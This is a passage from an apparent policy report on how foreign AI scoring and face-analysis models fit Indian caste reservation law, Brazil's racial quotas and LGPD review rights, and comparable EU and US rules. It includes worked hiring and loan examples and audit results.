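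Suppose the bank has ten posts, of which five are open, three are reserved for OBCs and two are reserved for Scheduled Castes (SC). Thirteen people apply. In order of merit they are G, G, OBC, G, SC, G, G, OBC, G, OBC, OBC, SC, SC, where G (general category) means someone with no vertical reservation.

- The five open posts go to ranks 1 to 5, who include one OBC and one SC candidate.
- The three OBC posts go to ranks 8, 10 and 11.
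- The two SC posts go to ranks 12 and 13.

An official who thinks the open posts belong to the general category would count ranks 3 and 5 against the quotas. Ranks 6 and 7 would then take the two freed open posts, and ranks 11 and 13 would lose their jobs. A list that ignored group would consist of ranks 1 to 10.

The Rajasthan High Court made this mistake when hiring for 2,756 clerical posts, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Reserved Candidates in General Category Seats*. Applicants took a written test, and those shortlisted went on to a typing test. The High Court drew up a separate shortlist for each category and kept reserved candidates off the open list. The cut-off for several reserved groups ended up higher than the open cut-off, so some candidates missed the typing test with marks that would have been enough if they had declared no group. In December 2025 the Supreme Court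 of India ruled against the High Court in *Rajasthan High Court v Rajat Yadav*, holding that "open" means open to all and that the open shortlist must come first. An employer would probably use a hiring score at this shortlisting stage, and software that sorted applicants by category before ranking them would repeat the error.

Marks and group alone do not always determine the result. Reserved candidates can often apply at an older age or sit an exam more times than other candidates. A central government memo of 1998, described in another judgment by the Supreme Court of India (2025), bars from open posts anyone who used such a concession. If the SC candidate at rank 5 had relied on a higher age limit, they would take an SC post, the candidate at rank 6 would get the fifth open post and the candidate at rank 13 would get no post. Other employers have different rules. The Deccan Herald's *Migration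 of reserved candidates to open category allowed if rules permit* (2026) reports a ruling in favour of such candidates in Maharashtra.

### Adding a guarantee for women or disabled people

Combining the two kinds of reservation confused Indian employers and courts for 25 years. Sönmez and Yenmez illustrate the problem with three posts, two open and one reserved for a caste group. One of the open posts must go to a woman. The candidates, from highest mark to lowest, are two general-category men, then a man and a woman from the caste group, then a general-category woman.

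Under a procedure the Supreme Court set in 1995, only the general-category woman could use the guarantee for women in the open posts. She had the lowest mark of all but got a job, while the higher-scoring reserved-group woman did not. The reserved-group woman could have won the same post by not declaring her caste. Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,067 Supreme Court and state high court cases about horizontal reservation.

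The court abandoned that procedure in 2020. The open post for a woman now goes to the woman with the highest mark, whatever her caste, so the three posts go to the top general-category man and both reserved-group candidates. Verdictum's *SC/ST/OBC PwD Candidates Equally Entitled To Compete For Unreserved PwD Posts* (2026) reports that the court has applied the same reasoning to open posts for people with disabilities.

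The law still doesn't settle whether a disabled woman fills one guaranteed place or two. Sönmez and Yenmez recommend one, partly because counting her twice makes the best selection hard to compute and can make one candidate's job depend on another's traits. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) counts her as filling both, but acknowledges that counting her once may help more disadvantaged people, though possibly with somewhat lower merit among those selected. A programmer would have to choose one rule, perhaps without knowing that the choice was a legal question.

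### The lawful list and standard fairness measures

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, meaning that people who would do well have the same chance of selection in every group. Group-blind selection requires that changing only a person's group never changes the result. The table applies these criteria to the three lists for the bank's ten posts. Percentages are given for the six general-category, four OBC and three SC candidates, in that order.

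| | Lawful list | Open winners counted against quotas | Group-blind list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks selected | 1–5, 8, 10–13 | 1–8, 10, 12 | 1–10 |
| Demographic parity | Violated: 50, 100, 100 | Nearly met: 83, 75, 67 | Violated: 100, 75, 33 |
| Equal opportunity, if only ranks 1–10 would do well | Violated: 50, 100, 100 | Violated: 83, 100, 100 | Met: 100, 100, 100 |
| Equal opportunity, if all 13 would do well | Violated: 50, 100, 100 | Nearly met: 83, 75, 67 | Violated: 100, 75, 33 |
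| Group-blind selection | Violated | Violated | Met |
| Reservation law | Met | Violated | Violated |

The lawful list fails all three fairness measures. Its four-fifths ratio is 0.50, so a US-style audit would report a serious disadvantage for the general category. The list that wrongly counts ranks 3 and 5 against the quotas just passes, with a ratio of 67 / 83 = 0.80. No other way of sharing the ten posts among these thirteen people brings the selection rates closer to equal. A provider that tuned its product to the US rule could therefore lead the bank to an unlawful result.

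A counterfactual audit would also flag a problem. If the candidate at rank 6 belonged to a Scheduled Caste, that person would get a reserved post and the candidate at rank 13 would lose one. The audit would correctly find that group membership changed the decision, but in this case the law requires it to.

The lawful list doesn't always favour reserved groups in this way. A quota fixes a group's share of posts, but the group's selection rate also depends on who applies. If 200 Dalits applied for the same two SC posts and none ranked high enough for an open one, only 1% of them would get a job, and the bank would still have complied. Demographic parity, which compares selection rates, therefore can't show whether an employer has followed the reservation rules.

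### Can the score stay group-blind?

A hiring model that only ranks applicants can be used in a reservation system without retraining, because its score doesn't need to take caste into account. Indian public examinations already produce a single merit list, and the employer applies reservation afterwards. A bank could treat the US score as a merit list and then apply reservation itself. This would address the quota problem, but it wouldn't make the score valid for Indian applicants.

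This approach fails if the product also selects who is interviewed. Suppose the provider's threshold of 60 falls between ranks 10 and 11, so the bank interviews only the top 10 candidates. After filling the open posts, it would have two OBC candidates for three reserved posts and no SC candidates for two. Three reserved posts would stay empty although qualified people had applied for them. The bank would need a lower threshold for the reserved lists, or no threshold beyond a minimum qualifying mark.

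If the provider had already adjusted the score to equalise selection rates between castes, the bank would apply one preference hidden in the score and then a second one required by law, and a rejected candidate could argue that the ranking no longer reflected merit. A recruiter who asks a chatbot for the ten best candidates has even less control, because the chatbot ranks and selects them in one step.

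### Why the bank needs a caste certificate

To apply the second step, the bank has to know who is entitled to a reserved post. In India a candidate proves this with a certificate from a government official. Letting a model infer the group from a surname might seem easier, since language models have evidently learned many of the links between surnames and groups.

*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) tested how well models infer caste from names, using land records from Bihar that state each owner's caste and public records of the legal category of elected village heads in Rajasthan. Accuracy differed greatly between the two states because names in Rajasthan lack consistent caste markers. In Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh are common, Google's Gemini correctly classified 93.3% of Scheduled Caste people, according to *Pre-Trained Language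 Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026). If a model with that accuracy decided eligibility, it would still deny the reservation to about 67 of every 1,000 people entitled to it. Such errors could be tolerable in an auditor's estimate for a whole group of applicants, but not in decisions about who gets a job.

Better name recognition would not solve the problem, because entitlement depends on facts that a name doesn't contain. The list of Scheduled Castes differs by state, and in Rajat Yadav the Supreme Court cited earlier rulings that someone certified in one state can't claim the benefit after moving to another, unless their caste is also on the list there. OBC status excludes better-off families, known as the "creamy layer", and the EWS quota depends on income and property. Candidates can also choose not to claim a reservation.

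Officials can also discriminate by guessing a person's caste. Under the 1995 procedure, they could keep women from reserved castes out of open posts for women, even if the women had not declared their caste. Sönmez and Yenmez document officials in parts of India who inferred caste from surnames or diplomas to do this. Requiring certificates can cause harm too, because the poorest Indians often lack official papers, as Sambasivan and colleagues point out. A bank can reduce that harm by giving applicants time and help to obtain a certificate.

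### Brazil's quotas and verification panels

Brazil has quotas for federal universities and for the federal civil service. Under a 2012 law, federal universities reserve at least half their places for students from public secondary schools. Within that half, the share of places for *preta*, *parda* and indigenous students must at least match their share of the state's population. If they make up 60% of the population, they get at least 30 of every 100 places at the university. Half of the places reserved for public-school students go to those from low-income families. Later amendments extended the quotas to people with disabilities and to quilombolas, members of communities that trace their history to people who resisted slavery.

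Brazil's university admissions system once had the same flaw as the Indian rule for women. Applicants chose one category and competed only there, so a Black student who applied for a reserved place could be rejected with a mark high enough for an open one. Sönmez and Yenmez credit an earlier study of Brazilian admissions with identifying the problem. Since a 2023 amendment, applicants compete for the open places first and for the reserved places only if they don't get an open one.

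A 2014 law reserved 20% of civil service posts for Black and brown candidates, according to *Politica de Cotas Etnico Raciais no Servico Publico Federal* (2026). Its replacement, *Lei nº 15.142, de 3 de junho de 2025* (Presidência da República, 2025), raises the total to 30% and also covers indigenous people and quilombolas. It applies to federal departments and federally controlled companies whenever they advertise two or more posts. As in India, candidates who win an open post don't count against the quota.

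The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.536, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025) divides the 30% into 25% for *preta* and *parda* candidates, 3% for indigenous people and 2% for quilombolas. Indigenous and quilombola candidates confirm their membership with documents, such as a statement signed by members or leaders of their community. *Preta* and *parda* candidates declare their own colour and then appear before a panel of five people of varied gender and colour.

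The Brazilian panel considers only the candidate's appearance on the day. It can't accept evidence about ancestry or a genetic test, and under the Diário Oficial da União's *Instrução Normativa Conjunta nº 261, de 27 de junho de 2025* (2025) it must also ignore old photographs and certificates from earlier panels. It decides by majority, but if there is reasonable doubt, the candidate's own declaration stands. A rejected candidate can appeal to three other people, and if neither decision was unanimous, the declaration also stands. In India, a caste certificate depends on descent, and appearance is irrelevant.

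No field in a US model corresponds to either test. The decree assigns the judgement to a panel of people, so a provider could not replace it by classifying candidates' photographs. A classifier trained on American categories would also not have learned to distinguish *parda* from *branca*.

Brazilian rules also apply to the earlier stages of a competition, where a hiring score would be most useful. When a single agency runs a competition in several stages, it must either let every quota candidate with the minimum mark continue or pass at least as many quota candidates as open ones. A single cut-off for everyone could easily break this rule. Quota candidates stay on both the quota and open lists, and those the panel rejects can continue in open competition only if their marks at each earlier stage were high enough. Because the panel may meet late in the process, the software would have to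 record which cut-offs each candidate passed.

### The US ruling of 2023

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The universities wanted a diverse student body, but the majority found their goals too vague for a court to measure. It also objected that race counted against some applicants and that the programmes had no clear end point. Applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives, as long as the university judges them as individuals.

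The ruling concerns admissions, where the court had already rejected racial quotas in 1978. For hiring, Congress went further in 1991 and forbade employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A US employer that set a lower cut-off for one racial group, as an Indian employer does for Scheduled Castes, would break that law. The United States has used quotas in the past, though. Sambasivan and colleagues mention New Deal quotas for Black workers and university quotas that limited the number of Jewish students.

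Brazil's Supreme Court, by contrast, unanimously upheld racial quotas at the University of Brasília in 2012 and upheld the civil-service quota in 2017. A Brazilian ministry would therefore break Brazilian law if it chose its staff using a US provider's race-blind selection setting, even though that setting complies with US law.

### Language models and reservation

No published test appears to have examined how language models apply or explain reservation. The Indian audits described earlier measure bias instead. The marriage ratings in *Sima AIunty*, for example, do not show whether a model can correctly identify who is eligible for an SC post.

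Research on US groups gives some reason to expect mistakes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them reward a model for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions of their own, half of which call for treating groups differently. One asks to which group a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director, where the right answer is Reform Jews rather than Presbyterians or nobody. They score the answers in two ways:

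difference awareness = A ÷ (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + D + E)

A is the number of times the model correctly singles out a group. B and C count its errors on the same questions, when it picks the wrong group or treats both alike. D and E count the times it singles out either group when it should treat them equally. The second score is necessary because a model that always singled out the right group on the first 1,000 questions, but also singled out a group on each of the other 1,000, would score 1 for difference awareness and only 0.5 for contextual awareness. Wang and colleagues report that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising legitimate differences.

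These results may understate models' ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether a situation called for treating groups differently before answering. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They conclude that models often fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. But giving a model the correct answer to the first question sometimes made its final decision worse. So a recruiter who tells a chatbot that reservation applies can't assume it will choose the right people.

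Some of the US questions, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, have debatable answers. Reservation is easier to test because the law usually determines the result. An auditor could give a chatbot the bank's thirteen candidates and the rules for its ten posts, and check whether it selects ranks 1 to 5, 8 and 10 to 13. Repeating the test with different names, marks and quotas would show whether the chatbot follows the procedure, counts candidates who win open posts against the quotas, or ignores group.

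## The right to have an automated decision reviewed: Brazil's LGPD

People who suspect that a model has treated them unfairly usually see only a rejection message, and they can hardly bring a discrimination claim without knowing how the company reached its decision. Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) gives them some ways to find out. Congress passed the law in 2018, and most of it took effect in September 2020. The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces it.

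### What the law requires of a foreign model

Under Article 3 of *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (Presidência da República, 2018), the LGPD applies if a company processes data in Brazil, collected the data there, or aims to serve people in Brazil or process data about them, wherever the company has its headquarters or keeps its data. The law also applies regardless of nationality, as stated in the EU's 2026 decision on Brazilian data protection, published on EUR-Lex. It therefore covers a US provider when a São Paulo bank sends it a loan application to score. It generally doesn't cover the records of US borrowers that the provider used for training, because those people were not in Brazil.

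Article 6 forbids processing personal data for "unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes". This is hard to apply to a provider that doesn't know the category *parda* exists, and so has no purpose concerning it. A claimant could answer that Brazil's anti-racism convention covers unintended effects. Other principles in the same article fit transfer failure better. They require data to be accurate and relevant to their use, and they require companies to take steps to prevent harm and be able to show that those steps work. A bank that had never tested a foreign scoring model on Brazilians would struggle to show this.

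Lenders may process ordinary personal data without consent to protect credit, but this ground doesn't extend to sensitive data such as racial origin. The stricter rules for sensitive data also apply to any processing that reveals such data and could harm the person. A model that inferred an applicant's colour from a photograph would probably fall under them, even if the application form had no question about colour. It is less clear whether a postcode "reveals" a person's race when it only makes one race more likely than another.

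Article 20 gives people the right to request a review of any decision that affects their interests and is based solely on automated processing, including decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. On request, the company must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, though it can withhold trade secrets. If it does, ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

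### How the human reviewer disappeared

The 2018 text gave people a right to review "by a natural person", meaning a human. In December 2018 a provisional measure, a presidential decree that takes effect immediately as law, removed those words, as Nazareno and Pinheiro explained in a note for the Chamber of Deputies. Congress restored the requirement for human review when it turned the measure into a permanent law in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that clause.

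The veto message, the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), argued that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. It also argued that the requirement would affect credit analysis, and so reduce the supply of credit, influence its price and even affect inflation. This overstated the requirement, because a company would have had to review only the decisions that people challenged. ANPD could also have made allowances for startups, since it was to write the detailed rules with each company's size and volume of data in mind.

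Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019, before the LGPD was in force, so Brazilians never could use the right to a human reviewer. Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from the federal government's IT company, concluded that another machine could now do the review. Companies may still offer human review. Silva and Silva's *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas*, a study of court rulings on Article 20, notes that the deletion left it unclear who has to carry out the review.

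### One refused loan

Suppose a woman in São Paulo applies for a loan of R$10,000 on a bank's website. The bank's software sends her details to a US provider, which returns a score of 480. The bank refuses anyone below 500, so the software rejects her within seconds.

She writes to the bank to ask for her data, the criteria behind the refusal and a review. The bank can't charge her for the request. Under the LGPD, the bank is the controller, which decides how to use her data, and the provider is normally an operator, which processes data on the controller's behalf. The bank has 15 days to send a full statement of the data it holds, where they came from and the criteria it used, but Article 20 sets no deadline for the review.

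Her case is simple because no employee took part. If a loan officer had glanced at the 480 before clicking "refuse", the bank could have argued that the decision was not solely automated and so fell outside Article 20. The law doesn't define how much an officer has to do for a decision to no longer count as solely automated.

The bank can tell her the score, the threshold and the details it sent to the provider, but not which of those details lowered the score, because it received only a number. Article 20 allows the bank to withhold trade secrets, but it contains no exception for information the bank never obtained. A bank that can't describe the criteria at all is therefore probably breaking the law. It can guard against this with a contract that requires the provider to send the main reasons with each score.

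If the provider withholds those reasons as a trade secret, the bank can pass that refusal on to the woman. She can then complain to ANPD, which may audit the model but doesn't have to. The audit clause mentions only refusals based on secrecy, so if the bank replies that it doesn't know the reasons, ANPD would have to rely on its general powers, such as ordering the bank to write a report on the risks of its data processing.

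Whether the review helps her depends on what went wrong. Perhaps the bank recorded her monthly income as R$1,500 instead of R$5,100. She can have that corrected, and the model may well then give her a higher score. But perhaps the model treats paying for household goods in instalments, which is routine in Brazil, as a sign of financial trouble. If the bank ran the same model again on the same correct data, the score would still be 480. An automated review of this sort can find errors in a person's data but not a transfer failure. For that, the bank would need a different model or an employee with the knowledge and authority to overrule the score.

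The bank has to answer her. BSA, a software industry association, told ANPD that operators should help controllers respond but should not have to deal with individuals directly, partly because operators often don't look at the data they store. This is reasonable, but it leaves her dependent on whatever the bank negotiated with the provider. If the provider also keeps her application to improve its own product, it is probably a controller for that use and would have to answer for it. If the bank runs the model on its own servers, the provider never handles her data and has no duties to her under the LGPD.

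She can also sue. The provider shares liability for any damage if it broke data protection law or ignored the bank's lawful instructions, and a judge can shift the burden of proof to the companies if her claim is plausible or the evidence is too hard for her to obtain. The bank is easier to pursue because it has assets in Brazil. ANPD's fines also affect a foreign provider less, because the maximum for each violation is 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million. A provider with Brazilian revenue of R$20 million a year would pay at most R$400,000 per violation. But ANPD can also suspend a company's data processing, a power that Bolsonaro vetoed in 2019 and Congress restored.

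A chatbot makes the same request harder to answer. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into one, asks for the best ten and chooses from those without reading the rest. The other 190 applicants could reasonably argue that their rejection was solely automated. The recruiter could show them the job description and the instructions to the chatbot. If asked, the chatbot would also give reasons for leaving someone out, but it would generate them afterwards, and they might not be what produced the list. Running the same instructions again could also return a different ten.

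### What the courts have decided

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for federal law other than the constitution, ruled on credit scores before the LGPD existed. In 2014 it held that scoring is lawful and that the formula is a business secret. In *Súmula 550* (2015), a one-sentence statement of its position, the court added that lenders don't need consumers' consent to use a score, but that consumers can ask which personal information went into it and where it came from. According to the court's summary of its case law, scoring also requires "maximum transparency" towards consumers. A bank could meet the duty in Súmula 550 by listing income, debts and address. The LGPD's duty to explain criteria ought to require more, such as which of these counted against the applicant.

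In the 2014 ruling, the court also made the lender and the scoring company jointly liable if a score relies on sensitive or excessive data, or if wrong or outdated data lead to a refusal. That would help the woman if the bank had mistyped her income, but would help her less if the model had misinterpreted her instalments. In 2016 the court added that a consumer who sues to see the data behind a score must first have asked for the data, and must show that the score was the reason for the refusal.

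More recent cases concern what credit bureaus may pass on. In October 2024, the STJ (2024) held that a bureau can open a file on someone without consent but needs consent to give third parties anything beyond the score. A foreign provider that wanted Brazilians' full repayment histories would therefore need their permission. The law on compensation is less settled. In August 2025, one panel of the court awarded damages to a man after a bureau sold his address, income and phone numbers without telling him, according to an industry federation's bulletin, FIEC (2025). Three months later, an opinion in another case, STJ (2025), took the position that people must prove harm to receive damages for the disclosure of non-sensitive data.

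The court's main ruling on Article 20 concerns drivers for ride-hailing apps. *O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo* (Velloso and Souza, 2025) quotes the contracts these drivers work under. Uber, a US company, could end a driver's contract without any reason at seven days' notice, or immediately for a breach. In some cases drivers could request a review, but they couldn't work in the meantime, and Uber's decision was final. Under its terms, 99, an app founded in São Paulo, could remove drivers at its own discretion without notice and permanently delete their data, which could leave nothing to review.

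In June 2024 the STJ held that the information behind a driver's removal is personal data and that the driver can demand the reasons and a review under Article 20. It also held that a platform can suspend a driver immediately for serious misconduct if the driver can present a defence afterwards. If the platform, which conducts the review, considers the defence and still finds a breach, the removal is not abusive in itself. The driver who brought the case lost. At least one Brazilian court has since relied on the ruling to uphold a removal where the platform had told the driver what the breach was and reconsidered the case.

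### ANPD's guidance and its order against Meta

ANPD has given companies little guidance on Article 20. In May 2025 it published a technical note summarising responses to a public consultation on AI and automated decisions. IAPP's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* (2025) described the note as part of ANPD's preparations for regulation and said it was still unclear how the right applies to actual AI systems. A São Paulo bank therefore had no official standard for a proper review or an adequate explanation.

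The agency's best-known AI decision was about training data. In June 2024 Meta, the US owner of Facebook and Instagram, introduced a privacy policy that allowed it to train AI models on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July ANPD ordered it to stop or pay R$50,000 a day. Meta had relied on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, which is not enough for sensitive data, and posts often reveal religion, politics or health. ANPD also objected that users had received too little information, that opting out was too difficult and that children's data lacked safeguards. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that month. ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude under-18s' data for the time being.

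The order shows that ANPD can move quickly against a foreign company with a large business in Brazil. It is weaker evidence of what the agency would do about a US provider that sells a score to three banks. The order also did not address how well Meta's models work for Brazilians. Keeping Brazilian posts out of the training data could even leave a model with less information about Brazil, and the same rules apply to anyone who wants to use local data to adapt a foreign model.

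### The AI bill

A bill before Congress since 2023, PL 2338/2023, would go further. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), it would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, with separate rules for each level. The Senate's text counts recruitment as high-risk. People affected by a high-risk system would have a right to an explanation, a right to contest the decision and, depending on the context, the risk and the state of the technology, a right to human supervision or review. Developers and users of high-risk systems would also have to assess how the systems affect rights. The rejected applicants in São Paulo would regain some of what the 2019 veto took away, and someone would have to consider the effects of a foreign hiring score before an employer used it.

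The bill has moved slowly since then. A special committee of the Chamber of Deputies held 12 public hearings on it between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the text was unfinished, and the Chamber's president was still waiting for an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The next month the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 others attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The Chamber can change the Senate's text, so a provider can't yet design a product around that text.

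A separate bill on consumers and AI would also restore human review and require audits for discrimination. A Chamber committee approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), but the bill is still at an early stage.

### The same refusal in the EU, the US and India

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR prohibits a company from making a solely automated decision about someone that has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view, and contest the decision.

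In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case almost identical to the São Paulo loan. A German credit bureau had given a bank a woman's credit score, the bank had refused her a loan, and the bureau would not tell her how it had weighed her data. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's quick glance at the score therefore doesn't take the case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the company that produced the score has duties to the borrower. The wording of Brazil's Article 20 doesn't settle either point.

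In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that a company could describe how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

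The São Paulo bank could use this idea even if the provider sends it only a score. If the contract allows test requests, the bank can resubmit the application, changing one detail at a time, and might learn, for instance, that an income R$600 higher would have raised the score from 480 to 503. That gives the borrower a usable explanation, but it doesn't establish whether income should carry so much weight in Brazil.

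A US lender must notify an applicant of a refusal without being asked, normally within 30 days of a complete application, and must either state the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Under the federal regulation, it isn't enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The applicant has no general right to have the decision reviewed, by a human or otherwise. US credit scores commonly come with reason codes for this purpose, so the São Paulo bank may only have to request them. The rule covers credit, so a US hiring score may have no such codes.

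India's 2023 data protection act gives people no right to an explanation or review of an automated decision. When its main duties take effect in May 2027, a borrower in Mumbai who is refused a loan will be able to ask for a summary of her data, correct errors and complain to the lender, then to a national board. Lenders will have to ensure that the data they use to make decisions about people are accurate and complete. The largest companies will also have to check that their software doesn't endanger people's rights, which could eventually lead some of them to test foreign models.

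### Is a GDPR-compliant system compliant in Brazil?

The GDPR inspired much of the LGPD, so European providers have some grounds for assuming that a product that complies with the first also complies with the second. A provider that offers every European a human review already exceeds what Article 20 of the LGPD requires. In January 2026 the European Commission also formally found that Brazil protects personal data to an adequate standard, but that decision only makes it easier to send data from the EU to Brazil and doesn't certify any product under Brazilian law.

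A provider that follows European rules can still break Brazilian law. The GDPR allows a month to answer a request for access, and longer in complex cases, so a company that follows its European schedule would miss Brazil's 15-day limit. The LGPD's Article 20 applies to any automated decision that affects a person's interests, whereas the GDPR's Article 22 requires a legal or similarly significant effect. An online shop might reasonably conclude that a small discount based on a customer's profile falls outside Article 22, yet still have to explain it in Brazil. A US provider that receives Brazilian data under the EU's standard contract clauses needs Brazil's own clauses or another ground in the LGPD for the transfer. Brazil's credit-register law also bars certain information, including social origin, from scores based on the register, even if the borrower consents.

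Legal scholars Silva and Cruz describe Article 20 as inspired by European law but with features of its own. Maranhão and a co-author argue that Brazil's rules on automated decisions differ from the EU's in substance, because Brazilian legislators framed the right as a right to review. A provider could address most of these differences with new deadlines, forms and contracts. It would still have to find out whether the score works for Brazilians, and its European compliance file would contain no evidence on that unless someone had tested the model on Brazilians.

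## Documented failures, and how to tell whether transfer caused them

Transfer caused a failure if a comparable model built on good local data would not have done the same harm. Otherwise, the harm has another cause, such as the police choosing a careless threshold or a task that no model can do well.

A comparable model does the same task with a similar design and budget. A workable standard for "good local data" is data that someone could realistically have collected and that covers the people the model will be used to assess. If the data had to be perfect, almost every mistake by a foreign model would count as a transfer failure. A foreign model could also look harmless if the standard allowed any records a local company already had, because the comparison might then be with a local model trained on decades of caste preference.

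The best evidence of whether transfer caused a failure comes from testing the imported model and a locally trained one on the same people. The African kidney study did this and found that a new formula fitted to local patients did no better than the imported ones. Usually nobody builds a local model, so most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers can also retrain the foreign model on local data and check whether the errors disappear, or test it under identical conditions on people from both countries. If it is wrong equally often in both groups, transfer did not cause the errors.

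It is harder to tell whether transfer caused a single failure. Suppose a foreign face recognition system scans 10,000 passengers at an Indian station and wrongly flags ten of them, while a system trained on good Indian data would wrongly flag four. Transfer then accounts for six of the ten false alerts, but none of the ten passengers could prove that theirs was one of the six.

### Face analysis and Indian women

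Face analysis services guess a person's gender or age from a photograph, while face recognition, which the police use, matches a face to stored photographs. Gender Shades, a 2018 US study, found that face analysis services misread the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Its photographs showed parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, so it gave no results for Indians.

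Jain and Parsheera (2021), in *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, ran a similar test on photographs of 32,184 Indian election candidates. The services were Amazon's, Microsoft's, Face++ from China, and FaceX from a company in Bengaluru. Face++ classified 14.68% of the women as men but misclassified almost none of the men. An earlier audit that used the Gender Shades photographs had put Face++'s error rate for women at 2.5%, so a buyer in India who relied on that audit would have expected about a sixth as many misclassified women as the Indian test found.

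FaceX, which might seem to be the local model that the test requires, misread the gender of almost 11% of the women and 1.35% of the men, while Amazon's gap was only about two percentage points. Jain told Scroll.in that the FaceX result surprised him, because an Indian company ought to have Indian clients and faces to learn from. Without access to the model, he could not tell whether its design or its data was at fault. The comparison therefore shows that a foreign service can do better than an Indian one, but not how well a model trained on good Indian data would have done.

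Later results also cast doubt on the idea that these services generally perform worse on Indian faces. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) tested three services on studio portraits of 142 people from New Delhi, and each got the gender right at least 93% of the time. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, by Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, reports gender accuracy for the same portraits and for studio portraits of Americans. Amazon's accuracy was about 97.3% for the Americans and 98.6% for the Indians, Microsoft's about 99.8% and 100%, and Face++'s about 93.5% and 93.0%. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write that performance in the Indian audits "degrades sharply", but this is true only of some services and some photographs.

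The Face++ average hides a difference between men and women. On the Delhi portraits, Face++ was 19 points less accurate for women than for men. On the American portraits, it was 21 points less accurate for Black women than for the groups on which it was most accurate. Its weakness with Indian women resembles one it already had with Black American women, so an auditor could have found a warning sign without any Indian photographs.

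Photographs taken outside a studio gave worse results. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* tested five services on website photographs of 6,579 cricketers. All five were right about at least 97% of the men from each group of countries. The table gives their accuracy for women.

| Service | Women from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa | Women from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies |
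|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| Amazon | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Face++ | 89.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepFace | 76.0% | 26.3% |
| Libfaceid | 30.3% | 15.2% |

Every service did worse on the second group, but that group's photographs may also have differed in lighting or quality, which the studio portraits held constant. Poor image quality can greatly reduce accuracy. When *Two-Face* altered the Delhi portraits to look like newspaper prints, the accuracy of Amazon and Face++ fell by at least 40 points.

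DeepFace, which was trained mostly on White faces, is open source, so Jaiswal and colleagues could retrain it, and this case comes closest to the test. They used 16 photographs, one man and one woman from each of the eight countries or regions. On 480 new photographs, accuracy for women from the second group rose from 30% to about 89%, so most of the error was avoidable. But accuracy for women from the first group also rose, from 70% to 100%, while accuracy for men fell from 100% to about 91% in the second group and 86% in the first. The retraining may have worked partly by making the model more likely to label anyone a woman, which a different threshold could also have done.

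DeepFace's extra errors on women from the second group are probably a transfer failure, because its training data are known to be unrepresentative and adding a little new data removed most of the gap. It is impossible to tell what caused Face++'s errors, because its training data are secret, its errors are not confined to Indians, and the one Indian service in the comparison had much the same problem.

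### Police face recognition in India

Sambasivan and colleagues describe a face recognition service that police stations in eight Indian states used. Its makers had started with a Western model and retrained it on photographs of Bollywood and regional film stars to reduce its bias. Photographs of film stars are easy to find, but the stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, conventionally attractive and able-bodied.

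Even large film datasets can contain few people. According to Open Magazine's *Face Value*, researchers in Hyderabad built one with 34,512 images of 100 actors, about 345 each. Nothing links this research dataset to the police service, but it illustrates the difficulty. A model trained on 345 pictures of one actor can learn how a face changes with expression and lighting, but it learns much less about how to tell apart two labourers who look nothing like any actor.

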